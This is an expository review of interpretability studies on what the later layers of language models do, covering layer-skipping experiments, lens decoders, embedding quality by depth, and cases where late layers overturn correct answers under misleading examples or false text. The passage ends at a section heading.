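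cosine = (a(l) + m(l)) · h(l) / (|a(l) + m(l)| |h(l)|)

A positive cosine means the layer strengthens what the stream already contains, and a negative cosine means it erases some of that content. A cosine near zero suggests the layer writes something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was near zero at the first layer, then mostly positive for a while, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Near the middle, at the depth where the updates shrank, it switched sharply back to positive.

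The layers in the second half have positive cosines, meaning they mostly reinforce what is already in the stream, but they can still do more than repeat it. The part of an update that points along the stream only makes the stream longer, and the next normalisation removes the extra length. A layer changes the prediction through the part at right angles to the stream, which can be large even when the cosine is positive. With a cosine of 0.2, for example, that part is 98 per cent as long as the whole update. Csordás and colleagues note that the measure misses new features when a layer writes them while also strengthening old ones.

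### What happens when a late layer is skipped

To find out what depends on a layer, Csordás and colleagues ran each problem twice, once normally and once with a single layer s skipped, so that the stream passed through that layer unchanged. They then compared what each later layer l wrote in the two runs. With u(l) for its normal update and ū(l) for its update when layer s is missing, the measure is

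effect of s on l = |u(l) − ū(l)| / |u(l)|

A value of 0 means layer l writes exactly the same update without layer s. A value of 1 means the change is as large as the original update. The value is the maximum over all tokens and problems rather than the average, in case a model only rarely needs some of its later layers.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers wrote, while skipping one in the second half had a much smaller effect. By this measure, layers in the second half depend little on each other's results.

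The later layers mattered about as much as the early layers for the model's predictions, so they are not redundant. Csordás and colleagues measured this as the distance between the model's output probabilities with and without a given layer, |y − ȳ|. For example, if skipping a layer lowered the probability of "New" from 70 to 60 per cent and raised that of "Manhattan" from 20 to 30, the distance would be about 0.14.

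Together, these two results are hard to explain by repetition. If the late layers duplicated each other's work, skipping one should barely change the prediction. If they were backups for one another, the layers above the skipped one should change their updates to compensate. The results fit better with each layer using information already in the stream to add its own adjustment to the scores. The prediction then depends on the sum of these adjustments, even though no layer requires the others' results.

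Using the maximum strengthens the finding that late layers have little effect on each other, since even the most sensitive token in the sample showed no large effect. But it weakens the finding that they matter for the prediction, because a layer scores highly if skipping it changes the output at just one token. Its effect on the output at a typical token may be much smaller.

Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the changes after it. Skipping a second-half layer hardly affected the later computation, apart from a few layers at the very top, and had little effect on the later predictions. Suppose the model works out a subtotal at one word of a problem and needs it again ten words later. These results suggest that the later position gets the subtotal from what the first half of the model computed at the earlier word. The second half's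 work at the earlier word mainly helps predict the next token.

They conclude that the second half of the model refines the probabilities of the current prediction, and they checked this with the logit lens. From about the middle layers on, the lens's output moved closer to the final distribution, and its top five tokens increasingly matched the model's final top five. This supports a shift towards the output at that depth, but it fits less well with refinement in the strict sense, which requires the leading candidates to be in place already. At mid-depth, the overlap between the two top fives was only beginning to rise, so the layers just above the middle may still be assembling the candidates. Alternatively, the candidates may already be there in a form that the logit lens, which tends to detect results late, can't decode.

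### How far the pattern extends

The results for Llama 3.1 8B and 405B were similar to those for the 70B model. The 70B version trained to follow instructions also showed a stark difference between the two halves, although all of its layers mattered somewhat more for future predictions.

The Qwen 3 models fit this pattern less well. In the 8B and 14B versions, late layers again had less influence on future tokens than earlier layers did, but the difference was smaller, and the size of the updates fell less with depth, especially in the 14B model. Qwen 3 32B, the clearest exception, used all its layers, and its early updates were less important than its late ones. Its lower layers seemed to collect information without building on what earlier tokens had computed, and the model began to combine information across tokens only at around layer 40 of 64. Even in this model, the late layers had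 a reduced effect on future predictions. So the change need not come at mid-depth, and a model can use its late layers heavily without passing on much of their results to later tokens.

Ten problems contain enough tokens to show a large and consistent difference between two halves of a model. But they are all the same kind of word problem, and such a small sample could easily miss a rare use of a late layer. The team also tested harder problems and deeper models on other data, and again found no sign that late layers build on earlier results. Skipping one layer at a time is a much milder intervention than permanently removing many layers, where small losses can accumulate.

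### Translation examples stop mattering partway up

An earlier study also found a point partway through the layers after which a model no longer needs part of its input. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) gave models five example translations in the prompt and had them translate between English and French. They labeled the sentences only "Q:" and "A:" so that the labels would not reveal the task. GPT-Neo 2.7B and BLOOM 3B could hardly translate from an instruction without examples, so they needed the examples.

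Sia and colleagues blocked all attention to the examples in a chosen layer and every layer above it, but still let the model attend to the sentence it had to translate. They repeated this for every starting layer and scored the translations with BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations. If the quality stayed the same, the layers below had already passed on everything the model needed from the examples.

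Blocking attention from a low layer reduced the scores to almost zero. As the starting layer moved up through the middle of the model, the scores rose steeply, sometimes by more than 20 BLEU points, and then levelled off well before the last layer:

| Model | Layers | Starting layer at which blocking the examples costs little |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | about 25 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | about 15 to 20 |
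| Llama 7B and Llama 7B-chat | 32 | about 14 into English, about 18 into French |

When Sia and colleagues varied the number of examples given to GPT-Neo and BLOOM, the scores still levelled off at the same layer.

A program could use this to save computation by no longer processing the examples above that layer. With n layers, k examples and a cut at layer r, Sia and colleagues estimate the saving as

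saving ≈ (n − r)/n × k/(k + 1)

The first factor is the share of layers above the cut. The second is the share of the prompt taken up by examples, assuming each is about as long as the sentence to translate. For Llama 7B with five examples and a cut at layer 14, the formula gives 18/32 × 5/6, or about 47 per cent, which they report as roughly 45 per cent. For translation into French, with a cut at layer 18, it gives about 36 per cent. These are estimates from the formula, not measured running times.

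This fits what Csordás and colleagues found about future tokens. Above the cut, nothing the layers compute at the examples' positions matters for the translation. But the late layers are still working on the translation itself. In a test on translation into French, Sia and colleagues also blocked attention to the English sentence, leaving only the words the model had already produced. GPT-Neo and the Llama models then never fully recovered their normal quality, however late the block began. By the late layers, these models no longer needed to attend to the examples, but they still needed to attend to the English sentence to choose each word.

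Another test gives some evidence that the layers overlap in what they do. Sia and colleagues switched off the whole attention step in one layer at a time. In GPT-Neo, this caused little loss of quality in any layer from about layer 15 upwards. Blocking attention to just the examples in all of those layers together did reduce quality, and the loss disappeared only when the block began at about layer 25. Between about layers 15 and 25, then, the model can do without any one attention step but not without all of them. Either several of the steps retrieve the same information from the examples, or each retrieves so little that removing one hardly affects the model.

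## Do the later layers lose the meaning and turn to another task?

The late layers work mostly on predicting the next token, and may overwrite the meaning of the words already read. Researchers have looked for this shift by decoding text from late vectors, changing vectors and watching the output, and using each layer's vectors for other tasks. Nearly all of these experiments show a shift towards the next token. The evidence that the meaning disappears is much weaker, because most of the methods that fail to find it in late layers could miss it even if it were there.

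### What decoders recover from late vectors

The descriptions that Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded with Patchscopes seem at first to show a meaning forming and then fading. When Vicuna 13B processed "Paris Hilton", the vector from layer 1 produced a description of a type of pasta, apparently because the last token, "ton", suggested "rigatoni". Vectors from layers 2 to 4 produced descriptions of a hotel company, and those from layers 5 and 6 produced descriptions of the socialite. From layer 7 onwards, the descriptions were of a placeholder or a variable.

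But these vectors came only from the first 10 of the model's 40 layers, so the late layers cannot be responsible. The later descriptions fit the letter "x", the placeholder for the inserted vector. For "James Bond", the vector from layer 10 produced a variable for the number of a film in the James Bond series, so it still carried information about Bond as well as the placeholder. In Pythia 12B, vectors for George Washington, the Titanic and two other names still gave fitting descriptions at layer 10.

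The evidence on late layers comes from a different test, on GPT-J. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took Wikipedia sentences that mention a subject, such as the United States, and inserted the vector at the subject's last token into a short prompt, such as "The largest city in x". With this method, called a Patchscope, vectors from early and middle layers led to the right answer more often than vectors from late layers. For some facts, accuracy depended heavily on the layer. When the fact was the colour of a fruit's inside, the Patchscope and the trained probe both averaged about 38 per cent over all layers, but the Patchscope's accuracy varied almost three times as much from layer to layer as the probe's.

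Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the decline to the training objective, which pushes late vectors towards the next token. They suspect that the fact becomes harder to extract but is not necessarily lost. In support, they cite earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, in which a linear decoder's accuracy fell in the late layers unless the fact was also the next token. This is good evidence for drift towards the next token, since a decoder that couldn't read late vectors should do badly in both cases.

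Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling LLMs*, decoded whole sentences from all 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They gave the model 1,400 short claims to check. At each layer, they added up the vectors at the last tokens of the nouns and verbs, and inserted the sum in place of an "x" at the input of a second prompt. That prompt held three worked examples, each with a claim, a verdict and a list of supporting facts. If the sum represented the original claim, the model should have continued with facts about it. Their appendix gives the results for three claims layer by layer:

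| Claim | Layers that yield facts about its subject | Text from higher layers |
|---|---|---|
| "Empress Matilda moved to Germany as a child" | 7 to 19 | facts about a different empress, Theodora (20 to 23), then a reply that the model doesn't understand |
| "Robin was murdered by the Joker in a 1989 book" | 5 to 19 | the Beatles (20 to 31), then a reply that the model doesn't understand |
| "Bojack Horseman's creator is also American" | 6 to 21 | the single character "1" (22 and 23), a stock phrase promising more facts, then a reply that the model doesn't understand |

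Across the whole sample, more than 90 per cent of the runs with vectors from layers 27 to 32 produced text without the required structure. Much of it was nonsense or referred to the Beatles, the subject of the last worked example. The last layers don't yield repeated facts or vaguer facts about the same subject. Repetition occurs in the middle of the stack, where the third claim names the show's creator at nearly every layer from 6 to 21. The closest thing to a vaguer fact is the swap of one empress for another.

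Other models failed differently on the claim about Robin. Llama 2 13B mostly answered "This statement is true" from layer 24 on. In several of its last layers, Llama 3 8B responded that it had received no claim to check. Falcon 7B wrote well-formed facts about the tennis player Rafael Nadal, and then about New York.

Bronzini and colleagues suggest that the model's attention shifts to the worked examples, perhaps because the late vectors contain few facts. They found that attention concentrated slightly on example tokens in the final layers. But that finding describes what the final layers do during a run, while the answers about the Beatles come from runs in which all the layers processed a vector that had already been through the final layers of another run, so the two findings aren't closely comparable.

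A simpler reason to expect failure is that the stream grows with depth. A sum of late vectors is therefore probably far longer than the word embedding it replaces, and the early layers' updates would hardly change its direction, whatever it contained. The raw embeddings from before the first layer also gave unstructured text in more than 90 per cent of runs. They had not drifted towards anything, so unstructured text on its own is poor evidence of drift.

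Even so, drift would produce the same replies. Late vectors at nouns and verbs should mostly encode the next tokens, and in "Robin was murdered by the Joker" these include "was" and "by". A sum of such predictions contains no claim to check. The experiment can't distinguish between vectors that mostly encode predictions and vectors that the early layers cannot process.

### What takes the place of the meaning

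The Jacobian lens avoids this mismatch because it reads each layer through a matrix calculated for that layer. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to count to five and introspect deeply. It outputs only the count, but the middle-layer readout includes "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done". In the last few layers, the readout switches to the next token.

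The researchers found this pattern more generally. Words for abstract concepts dominate a band that runs from about a third of the way up the stack to shortly before the output (layers 38 to 92 in the paper's numbering). Above it are what they call "motor" layers, by analogy with the brain regions that drive movement. They compared the readouts across layers in several ways:

- The lens's top words rarely match the model's next token in the early layers. The match improves slowly through the middle band and jumps in the final few layers.
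- In the middle band, the same word tends to stay at the top of the readout over neighbouring positions in the text. In the final layers this persistence falls back towards chance, so the readout changes from token to token.
- The scores are concentrated on a few words in the middle band and less so in the last few layers.

Some of this follows from the definition of the lens. At the final layer, the derivative of the final vector with respect to itself is the identity matrix, and its derivative with respect to earlier positions is zero:

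∂h_final(t′)/∂h_final(t) = I if t′ = t, and 0 if t′ > t

At the top of the stack, the average J is a multiple of the identity and the normalisation removes the factor, so the Jacobian lens has to give the model's own output scores. Its agreement with the next token there is expected, but the researchers also discovered that other words rank above the next token until very close to the end. The switch may be less abrupt than it looks, since they sampled only some of the layers and found a more gradual change in some models.

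A test on the weights supports the same conclusion without using the readouts. The researchers gave each feed-forward step a vector along one lens direction and compared the size of its output with the size for random directions. In the middle band, the lens directions produced outputs up to about ten times as large, and this ratio fell again in the final layers. The attention heads that best copy lens directions from one position to another are mostly in the first half of the band. So the model seems to copy these concepts to other positions well before it starts preparing the output, and the final layers seem to use them less as input for further computation.

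Information about the next token is present well before it dominates the model's internal vectors. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted vectors into a prompt that listed random tokens, each followed by itself, which encouraged the model to name whatever the vector represented. They inserted each vector at the layer it came from, ran the remaining layers, and compared the result with the token the model had originally predicted. From layer 10 upwards, this recovered the next token better than the logit lens or a tuned lens in all four models tested, including GPT-J and Llama 2 13B. The remaining layers helped produce the prediction, but that one vector was all they had from the original text. The vector can therefore contain enough to determine the next token at depths where a better-suited decoder still finds an abstract concept. The concept gradually gives way to the next token as the dominant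 content, and the change need not happen at any one layer.

If late vectors specialise in the next token, they should be less useful for other tasks. Skean, Arefin and colleagues tested this in *Layer by Layer* (2025), using 32 tasks from a standard benchmark for text embeddings, which are vectors used to classify, group or rank texts. They took embeddings from every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

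A small part of this advantage comes from comparing the best of many layers with a single last layer, because chance alone would give some intermediate layer a slight lead. But chance wouldn't repeatedly put the best layers near mid-depth or produce a gap of 16 per cent. Skean and colleagues conclude that the last layer can become too specialised in the training objective. The result also held for Mamba, which isn't a transformer, and for BERT, which learns to restore hidden words, so late specialisation doesn't depend on attention or next-token prediction.

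The training objective does seem to affect how strongly the layers differ. Skean and colleagues measured how far the token vectors within one text spread out, using the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of their inner products:

entropy = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i = λ_i / Σ λ

If four tokens have vectors that all point the same way, only one eigenvalue is above zero and the entropy is 0. If the four vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, each p is a quarter and the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. In models that predict the next token, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, while in BERT it stayed more stable. Image models that predict the next part of a picture showed the same dip, so Skean and colleagues attribute it to the training objective rather than to language. Plausibly, the tokens of a text share information about its content in the middle layers,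 and their vectors spread out again as the model prepares a separate prediction at each token.

### The depth at which the answer takes over

Decoders show what a vector contains, but not whether the model uses it. To find out what the model uses, Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, changed the vectors while the model was doing calendar arithmetic. A typical problem is to name the month four months from January (May). They ran all 144 combinations of starting month and interval on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which answered 95, 85 and 70 per cent correctly when limited to the twelve months.

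In one version, they changed the input. To turn January into March at layer l, they added the difference between the average vectors for the two months at that layer:

V(l) = average h(l) at "March" − average h(l) at "January"

The correct answer then becomes July. In the other version, they left the input alone and changed the vector at the last position. There they added the difference between the average last-position vectors for prompts that the model answers with July and for those that it answers with May. In both versions, they measured how far the intervention moved the scores towards the new answer:

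shift = [score(July) − score(May)] after − [score(July) − score(May)] before

Changing the input had a larger effect than changing the prediction in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and a smaller effect in roughly the last third. All three models showed this pattern. Changing the interval ("four") instead of the month produced the same pattern, so the result didn't depend on the input and the answer both being months.

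The experiment shows that the last position comes to depend on information it has already received, and that its vector then contains the answer in a form that the remaining layers use. It doesn't show that the vector at "January" stops representing January in the last third because, as with any patching at an earlier position, the change may come too late to matter.

Haim and McNamee also examined how the vectors represent this answer. They took 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text, compared pairs of vectors at each layer, and checked whether similar vectors led to similar predictions. For vectors at different tokens, the angle between them was unrelated to the predictions in the early layers. The two became related at about the depth where interventions began to change the prediction in the calendar task. When the words were in random order, there was no consistent relationship. In the calendar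 task, replacing only the direction of the last position's vector changed the answer in the last third of the layers. Changing only its length had no effect at any depth, which makes sense because each step normalises the vector before using it.

Replacing the direction of an input token's vector in this way didn't change the answer at any layer, even where adding a vector had worked. Haim and McNamee take this as a sign that direction has a special role in late prediction. But the replacement may also remove too much, because it overwrites everything else that the vector at "January" held, while addition leaves most of it in place.

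These studies place the change at quite different depths:

| Study | Sign of the change | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | the best layer for embedding tasks | often near the middle |
| Bronzini and colleagues | the decoded text leaves the subject of the claim or loses its structure | 62 to 75 per cent in the three examples |
| Haim and McNamee | changing the prediction works better than changing the input | about two thirds |
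| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | the lens readout switches to the next token | shortly before the output |

Differences between the models may explain some of the spread, but the methods would probably give different results on a single model too. Performance on an embedding task can drop as soon as information about the next token interferes with comparisons between texts. The Jacobian lens registers a switch only when the next token outranks every other word. It also corrects for each layer's format, unlike the raw insertions into Llama 2. This correction may explain why the lens finds abstract content closest to the output. If it does, part of the early decline in the decoded facts comes from the decoder.

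### Are the late layers more generic?

Predictions become more specific in the late layers, although these layers are sometimes described as generic. In Gupta and colleagues' readouts of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over three quarters of predictions at the first layer but only about a third at the output. The early predictions are generic because little context has arrived by then, and without context the safest guess is "the" or a comma.

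Even so, a decoded description of the same text could become vaguer with depth, because it covers what the words so far refer to, whereas the lens shows which word the model predicts next. At "Liberty", in "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the prediction might go from "," to "is" as the model comes to expect a verb. The new prediction suits the sentence better but identifies the monument no better than the comma did. A decoder describing the vector near the top of the stack may then find a strong signal for "is" and only a weak one for the statue. At "in", by contrast, the prediction goes from something like "the" to "New", so the vector becomes more specific about both the next word and the subject of the text.

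Common words also remain common at the output. If the ten most frequent tokens make up about a third of the final predictions, then about a third of the predicted tokens have almost no subject matter. A description based on one of these tokens would be empty even if the layers had worked perfectly.

Calling content "generic" also blurs the difference between vague and local. In the Jacobian lens readouts, the middle layers hold concepts that persist over several positions, while the final layers hold words that change from one position to the next, so in that sense the middle layers are more general. The final layers lose the connection to the surrounding passage but become more precise about a single token. Neither the lens readouts nor the text decoded from Llama 2 shows the late layers moving from specific facts to general ones about the same subject.

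### Is the meaning gone or only unreadable?

For the descriptions of names such as Paris Hilton, Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted each vector at the layer it came from, so vectors from late layers may have had too few layers left to process them. That doesn't explain their results for facts in GPT-J, where they tried every insertion layer, or the results from Llama 2, where the vectors entered at the very bottom.

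Those two experiments may instead suffer from the mismatch between late vectors and early layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest using a more flexible map between the two layers, but they leave testing it on late-layer facts to future work. They have trained linear maps, with an added constant, to move vectors from a smaller model into a larger one of the same family. Afterwards, the larger model's top token matched the original prediction in up to 70 per cent of cases for Vicuna and 80 per cent for Pythia. So a simple map can carry information about the next token between quite different formats, but it remains unknown whether one can also carry the meaning of a name out of a late layer.

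One experiment hints that lower layers can still use the meaning in vectors from later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic. The model could answer each step alone but often failed to combine them. They took the vector at the end of the phrase that describes the company and inserted it where the second step needs a company name. Inserting it into layers 6 to 16 worked best, and vectors from most source layers succeeded there without being transformed first. At least some vectors from above the middle must therefore still identify the company in a form that lower layers can use. But the test had only 46 questions, and the 50 per cent success rate counts a question as solved if any combination of layers worked, so it provides little evidence about the last few layers.

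The embedding tasks provide broader evidence, because the best layer beat the last by only 2 to 16 per cent. If the last layer had lost the meaning of the text, it would do much worse at sorting texts by topic or finding similar ones. The word lists for "Iron Man" in GPT-2 also suggest that late layers keep the meaning, since they still included "Marvel" and "Stark" at layer 40 of 48.

Good prediction also requires keeping some of the meaning. "Stands" is more likely after the name of a monument than after the name of a company, and a monument's name is more likely to be followed by "was built" than by "was born". The final vector sets the probabilities of all these continuations, so it has to reflect what kind of thing the name refers to. It doesn't have to reflect the monument's location or architect unless they affect the next word. We should therefore expect drift to selectively weaken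 details that the next token doesn't depend on. The linear decoder results fit this, since the decoder stayed accurate in the late layers only for facts that the model was about to state.

Information could also remain in a form that no linear decoder can read, for example if the vector's directions represented combinations of facts instead of single ones. A failed probe can't rule this out. Swapping vectors at the subject's position can't either, because near the final layer it has little effect whatever the vectors contain.

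## Can the later layers spoil a correct answer?

Late layers can also replace a correct answer at the last position, for example if "New" leads there at layer 20 but "Washington" leads at the output. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) studied such cases in image classifiers in *Shallow-Deep Networks*. They say a network overthinks when it keeps computing after an earlier layer already supports the correct answer. Overthinking is wasteful if the final answer is still correct, since the extra layers only add computing time, and destructive if the final answer is wrong. (The word now also describes models that keep writing out their reasoning after reaching the answer, and *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) makes a similar distinction for those.) Wasteful overthinking is close to saturation. Destructive overthinking is harder to establish, because it is easy to find a correct answer in the middle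 of a network when you know what to look for.

### Choosing the best layer in hindsight

Kaya and colleagues attached six small classifiers to VGG-16, an image network, at points between 15 and 90 per cent of its total computation. They trained the classifiers without changing the network. On small pictures from 200 classes, the final layer was right for about 59 per cent of images. For another 16 per cent, it was wrong but at least one of the six classifiers was right. They call this the destructive effect and say that without it, accuracy would ideally reach 75 per cent.

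But this count uses the correct label to decide which prediction to trust. If n layers guess independently, each with probability p of being right, then

P(at least one is right) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If six layers each guessed at random between two answers, at least one would be right in 98 per cent of cases, but the final layer would be right in only 50 per cent. The network would then appear to spoil many correct answers, although they were all lucky guesses. Real layers mostly agree with their neighbours, and a lucky guess among 200 classes is rare, so chance inflates the figure for VGG-16 much less than this. Even so, the best single internal classifier scored only 59.3 per cent, compared with 58.6 for the final layer. Stopping at the first sufficiently confident prediction raised accuracy to 60.4 per cent at most, so both methods recovered less than 2 of the 16 points. One reason is that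 the correct predictions that later layers overturned had an average confidence of only about 0.3, half that of other correct predictions.

Picking the best layer for each dataset in hindsight is a milder version of the error. The final layer is one of the candidates, so the chosen layer can never do worse than it. *When Less Compute Is More* (2026) reports gains of 4.7 to 7.3 per cent from this method in three models that detect outliers in data. When the models stopped at the same layer for every dataset, their average performance at best roughly matched that of the final layer.

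A rule that doesn't use the correct answer avoids this problem but can still choose badly. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) gives a simple example with two possible answers. Each layer outputs only the wrong answer on 5 per cent of inputs and both answers on the rest, so its output includes the correct answer 95 per cent of the time. If the program stops at the first layer that outputs a single answer, that answer is always wrong. With ten layers whose errors fall on different inputs, the error rate is 50 per cent.

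Kaya and colleagues did find one clear case of damage at fixed layers. They tested a VGG-16 network that an attacker had trained to label any picture with a small white square as a dog. On pictures with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87 per cent of the time, the fifth 76 per cent, the sixth 38 per cent and the final layer 12 per cent. Choosing the layer in hindsight could not produce a fall this large, but the attacker had deliberately trained this network to fail.

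### Wrong examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary language models. They gave the models text-classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. The examples had correct labels in one version and consistently wrong labels in the other, so that in a toy task every vegetable might be labelled "sport". They asked for the label of a new input and counted how often the model preferred the true one.

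Wrong examples lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 percentage points, averaged over 14 datasets. In tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly predicted the particular wrong label that the examples had paired with that kind of input.

To see where this happened, Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were correct or wrong. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct examples and fall with wrong ones. In the ten other models, the accuracies also diverged partway through the layers, for instance at about layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B.

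They then removed parts of the later layers to find out which caused the fall. An attention step consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each choose for themselves where to attend. Halawi and colleagues set the output of all late heads to zero, then that of all late feed-forward steps, then both. "Late" means after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

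| Model | Examples | Full model | No late attention | No late feed-forward | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | wrong | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J | correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | wrong | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT2-XL | correct | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | wrong | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | correct | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

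In GPT-J, removing late attention recovers almost as much as removing whole layers, while removing the feed-forward steps recovers almost nothing. This makes sense because the wrong labels appear earlier in the prompt, and only attention can carry information from there. The 10-point gain is also too large to come from a lucky choice of layer, and GPT-J without late attention beat the full model on all but one dataset. The evidence from the other two models is much weaker, since removing late attention gains 2 to 4 points in GPT2-XL and nothing in GPT-NeoX. Llama 2 7B gives better evidence that later layers can spoil a correct answer, since its predictions at layer 19 beat its final ones on all 14 datasets. If each comparison with the final layer were a coin toss, the chance that any of the 32 layers would win on all 14 datasets would be at most 0.2 per cent.

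Halawi and colleagues also looked for individual heads that copy the wrong labels. They scored each head by where it attends from the new input:

score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to other labels) / (number of labels − 1)

When the new input is "beet", a head with a high score attends to the wrong label, "sport", that follows "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" in the examples. Researchers removed the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1 per cent of the total. This closed 38.9 per cent of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples and reduced accuracy only slightly when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads had little effect. The researchers chose the heads on the toy task and tested them on the other 14 datasets, so the result cannot come from picking heads that happened to suit those datasets. More than 60 per cent of the gap remained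 and must have other causes.

In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of overthinking in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. To choose a layer, their program stops at the first one whose confidence passes a threshold, which they set on separate calibration data. If no layer passes, it uses the answer the model gives without any examples. On some tasks, one threshold limited the harm from wrong examples and kept most of the benefit of correct ones, but on others, reducing the harm also reduced the benefit.

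### When following the prompt is the task

The late layers in these experiments continued the text of the prompt, as they had learned to do in training. If a prompt labels forty vegetables as "sport", then "sport" is a good prediction for the next vegetable's label, and is wrong only by the ordinary meaning of the word. This counts as a spoiled answer in the experiment, but a person given the same list might well conclude that the task was to use the new labels.

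In a control experiment, Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Accuracy again fell in the late layers when the examples used the reversed assignment. But the experimenters had matched letters to reviews arbitrarily, so a model that learned the reversed assignment from the examples had learned the only rule it was shown. The middle layers did better than chance with the original labels but not with the letters. With the original labels, the late layers therefore seem to replace a correct answer based on what "positive" normally means with an answer based on the examples.

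Sometimes the prompt does make clear that its examples should not decide the answer. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 questions preceded by examples of a pseudoscientific rule. The wording hints that the rule is, say, someone's personal theory, and the question asks for the real answer. Models still often followed the examples. Among answers that matched either the real or the false rule, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real one 55 per cent of the time, and the five other leading models did so less than half the time. In the Qwen3 family, increasing the size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters made models much better at learning from examples (from 45 to 72 per cent on a separate test) but slightly worse at resisting false ones (from 28 to 24 per cent).

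The late layers may spoil the correct answer here, but the evidence is weak. Li, Liu and colleagues searched Qwen3-4B for feed-forward neurons that the examples activate and that favour the false answer. They found the strongest in layers 33 to 35, the last three, though they searched only from layer 24 upwards. When they reset the 50 strongest neurons to their values without the examples, the real answer's score rose by 0.07 relative to the false one. Resetting random neurons had almost no effect, so the influence is probably real, but it is far too small to explain most of the errors.

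### When the text contradicts the picture

Models that read both images and text offer a cleaner test, because the picture fixes the correct answer. In *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 5,969 questions about pictures and wrote two short descriptions for each. The descriptions differed only in one claim, which was true in one and false in the other. For the layer-by-layer analysis, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly all five times when given the true description.

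At each layer, they read off the probabilities of the answer that the picture supports and the one that the text supports:

preference = log [ P(picture's answer) / P(text's answer) ]

When LLaVA-1.6-7B wrongly followed the text, the average preference was positive in the early and middle layers, favouring the picture, and turned negative in the late ones. In one example, the picture shows a yellow banana and the text calls it brown. "Yellow" reached first place between layers 19 and 21, then fell to about tenth, and the model answered "brown".

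To summarise this across questions, they located the sharpest change in each model run and compared the average preference before and after it. The preference moved towards the text's answer in 85 per cent of the failures, and towards the picture's answer in 89 per cent of the cases where the model resisted the false text. These figures measure the direction of movement, not how often the picture's answer ranked first at some earlier layer. They also follow partly from sorting the runs by their final answer. If the middle layers had no preference, each run would still have to move towards the answer it ended with.

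The positive average in the middle layers is better evidence, since sorting by outcome doesn't produce it. But the answer may not have come from the picture. Bananas are usually yellow, so the word "banana" in the question could have been enough to rank "yellow" first. Running the same prompts without the picture would distinguish between these explanations.

Li, Cheng and colleagues also propose a correction that doesn't need to know the right answer. It takes the layer just before the sharpest change in the predicted probabilities, finds the top word w there, and checks how much of its probability survives to the output:

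retention = min(1, P_final(w) / P_middle(w))

λ = P_middle(w) · (1 − retention)

new scores = (1 − λ) · final scores + λ · middle scores

In a made-up example, "yellow" has a probability of 80 per cent at the middle layer and 10 per cent at the end, and "brown" has the rest. Retention is 0.125 and λ is 0.7, so the middle layer gets 70 per cent of the weight. "Yellow" then wins with about 58 per cent. If "yellow" had kept its 80 per cent, λ would be zero and the output would not change.

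The correction improved accuracy in all five models. This table, again in per cent, compares it with the accuracy that each model reached when the text was true:

| Model | True text | False text | False text, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 50.7 | 39.6 | 44.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38.7 | 36.2 | 41.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 54.9 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 81.2 | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 91.3 | 75.6 | 77.4 |

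On a second benchmark with yes-or-no questions, the gains reached 9.4 points. The rule doesn't use the correct answer, so these gains are free of the hindsight error and show that the middle layers hold something useful that the output lacks. In LLaVA-1.6, the correction recovers more than half of the loss caused by the false text. In Qwen3-VL, the strongest of the five models, it recovers about an eighth, so most of that model's errors must have another cause or leave no confident answer to restore.

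Unusually, LLaVA-1.5 is more accurate with false text after the correction than with true text without it, so the correction must do more than undo the effect of the false claim. The correction also improved the models' scores on a test of whether an object is in a picture, where no text contradicts the image. Mixing in an earlier prediction may help these models in general, perhaps because their late layers rely too much on what usually appears in text.

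### A shrinking lead is not always a worse answer

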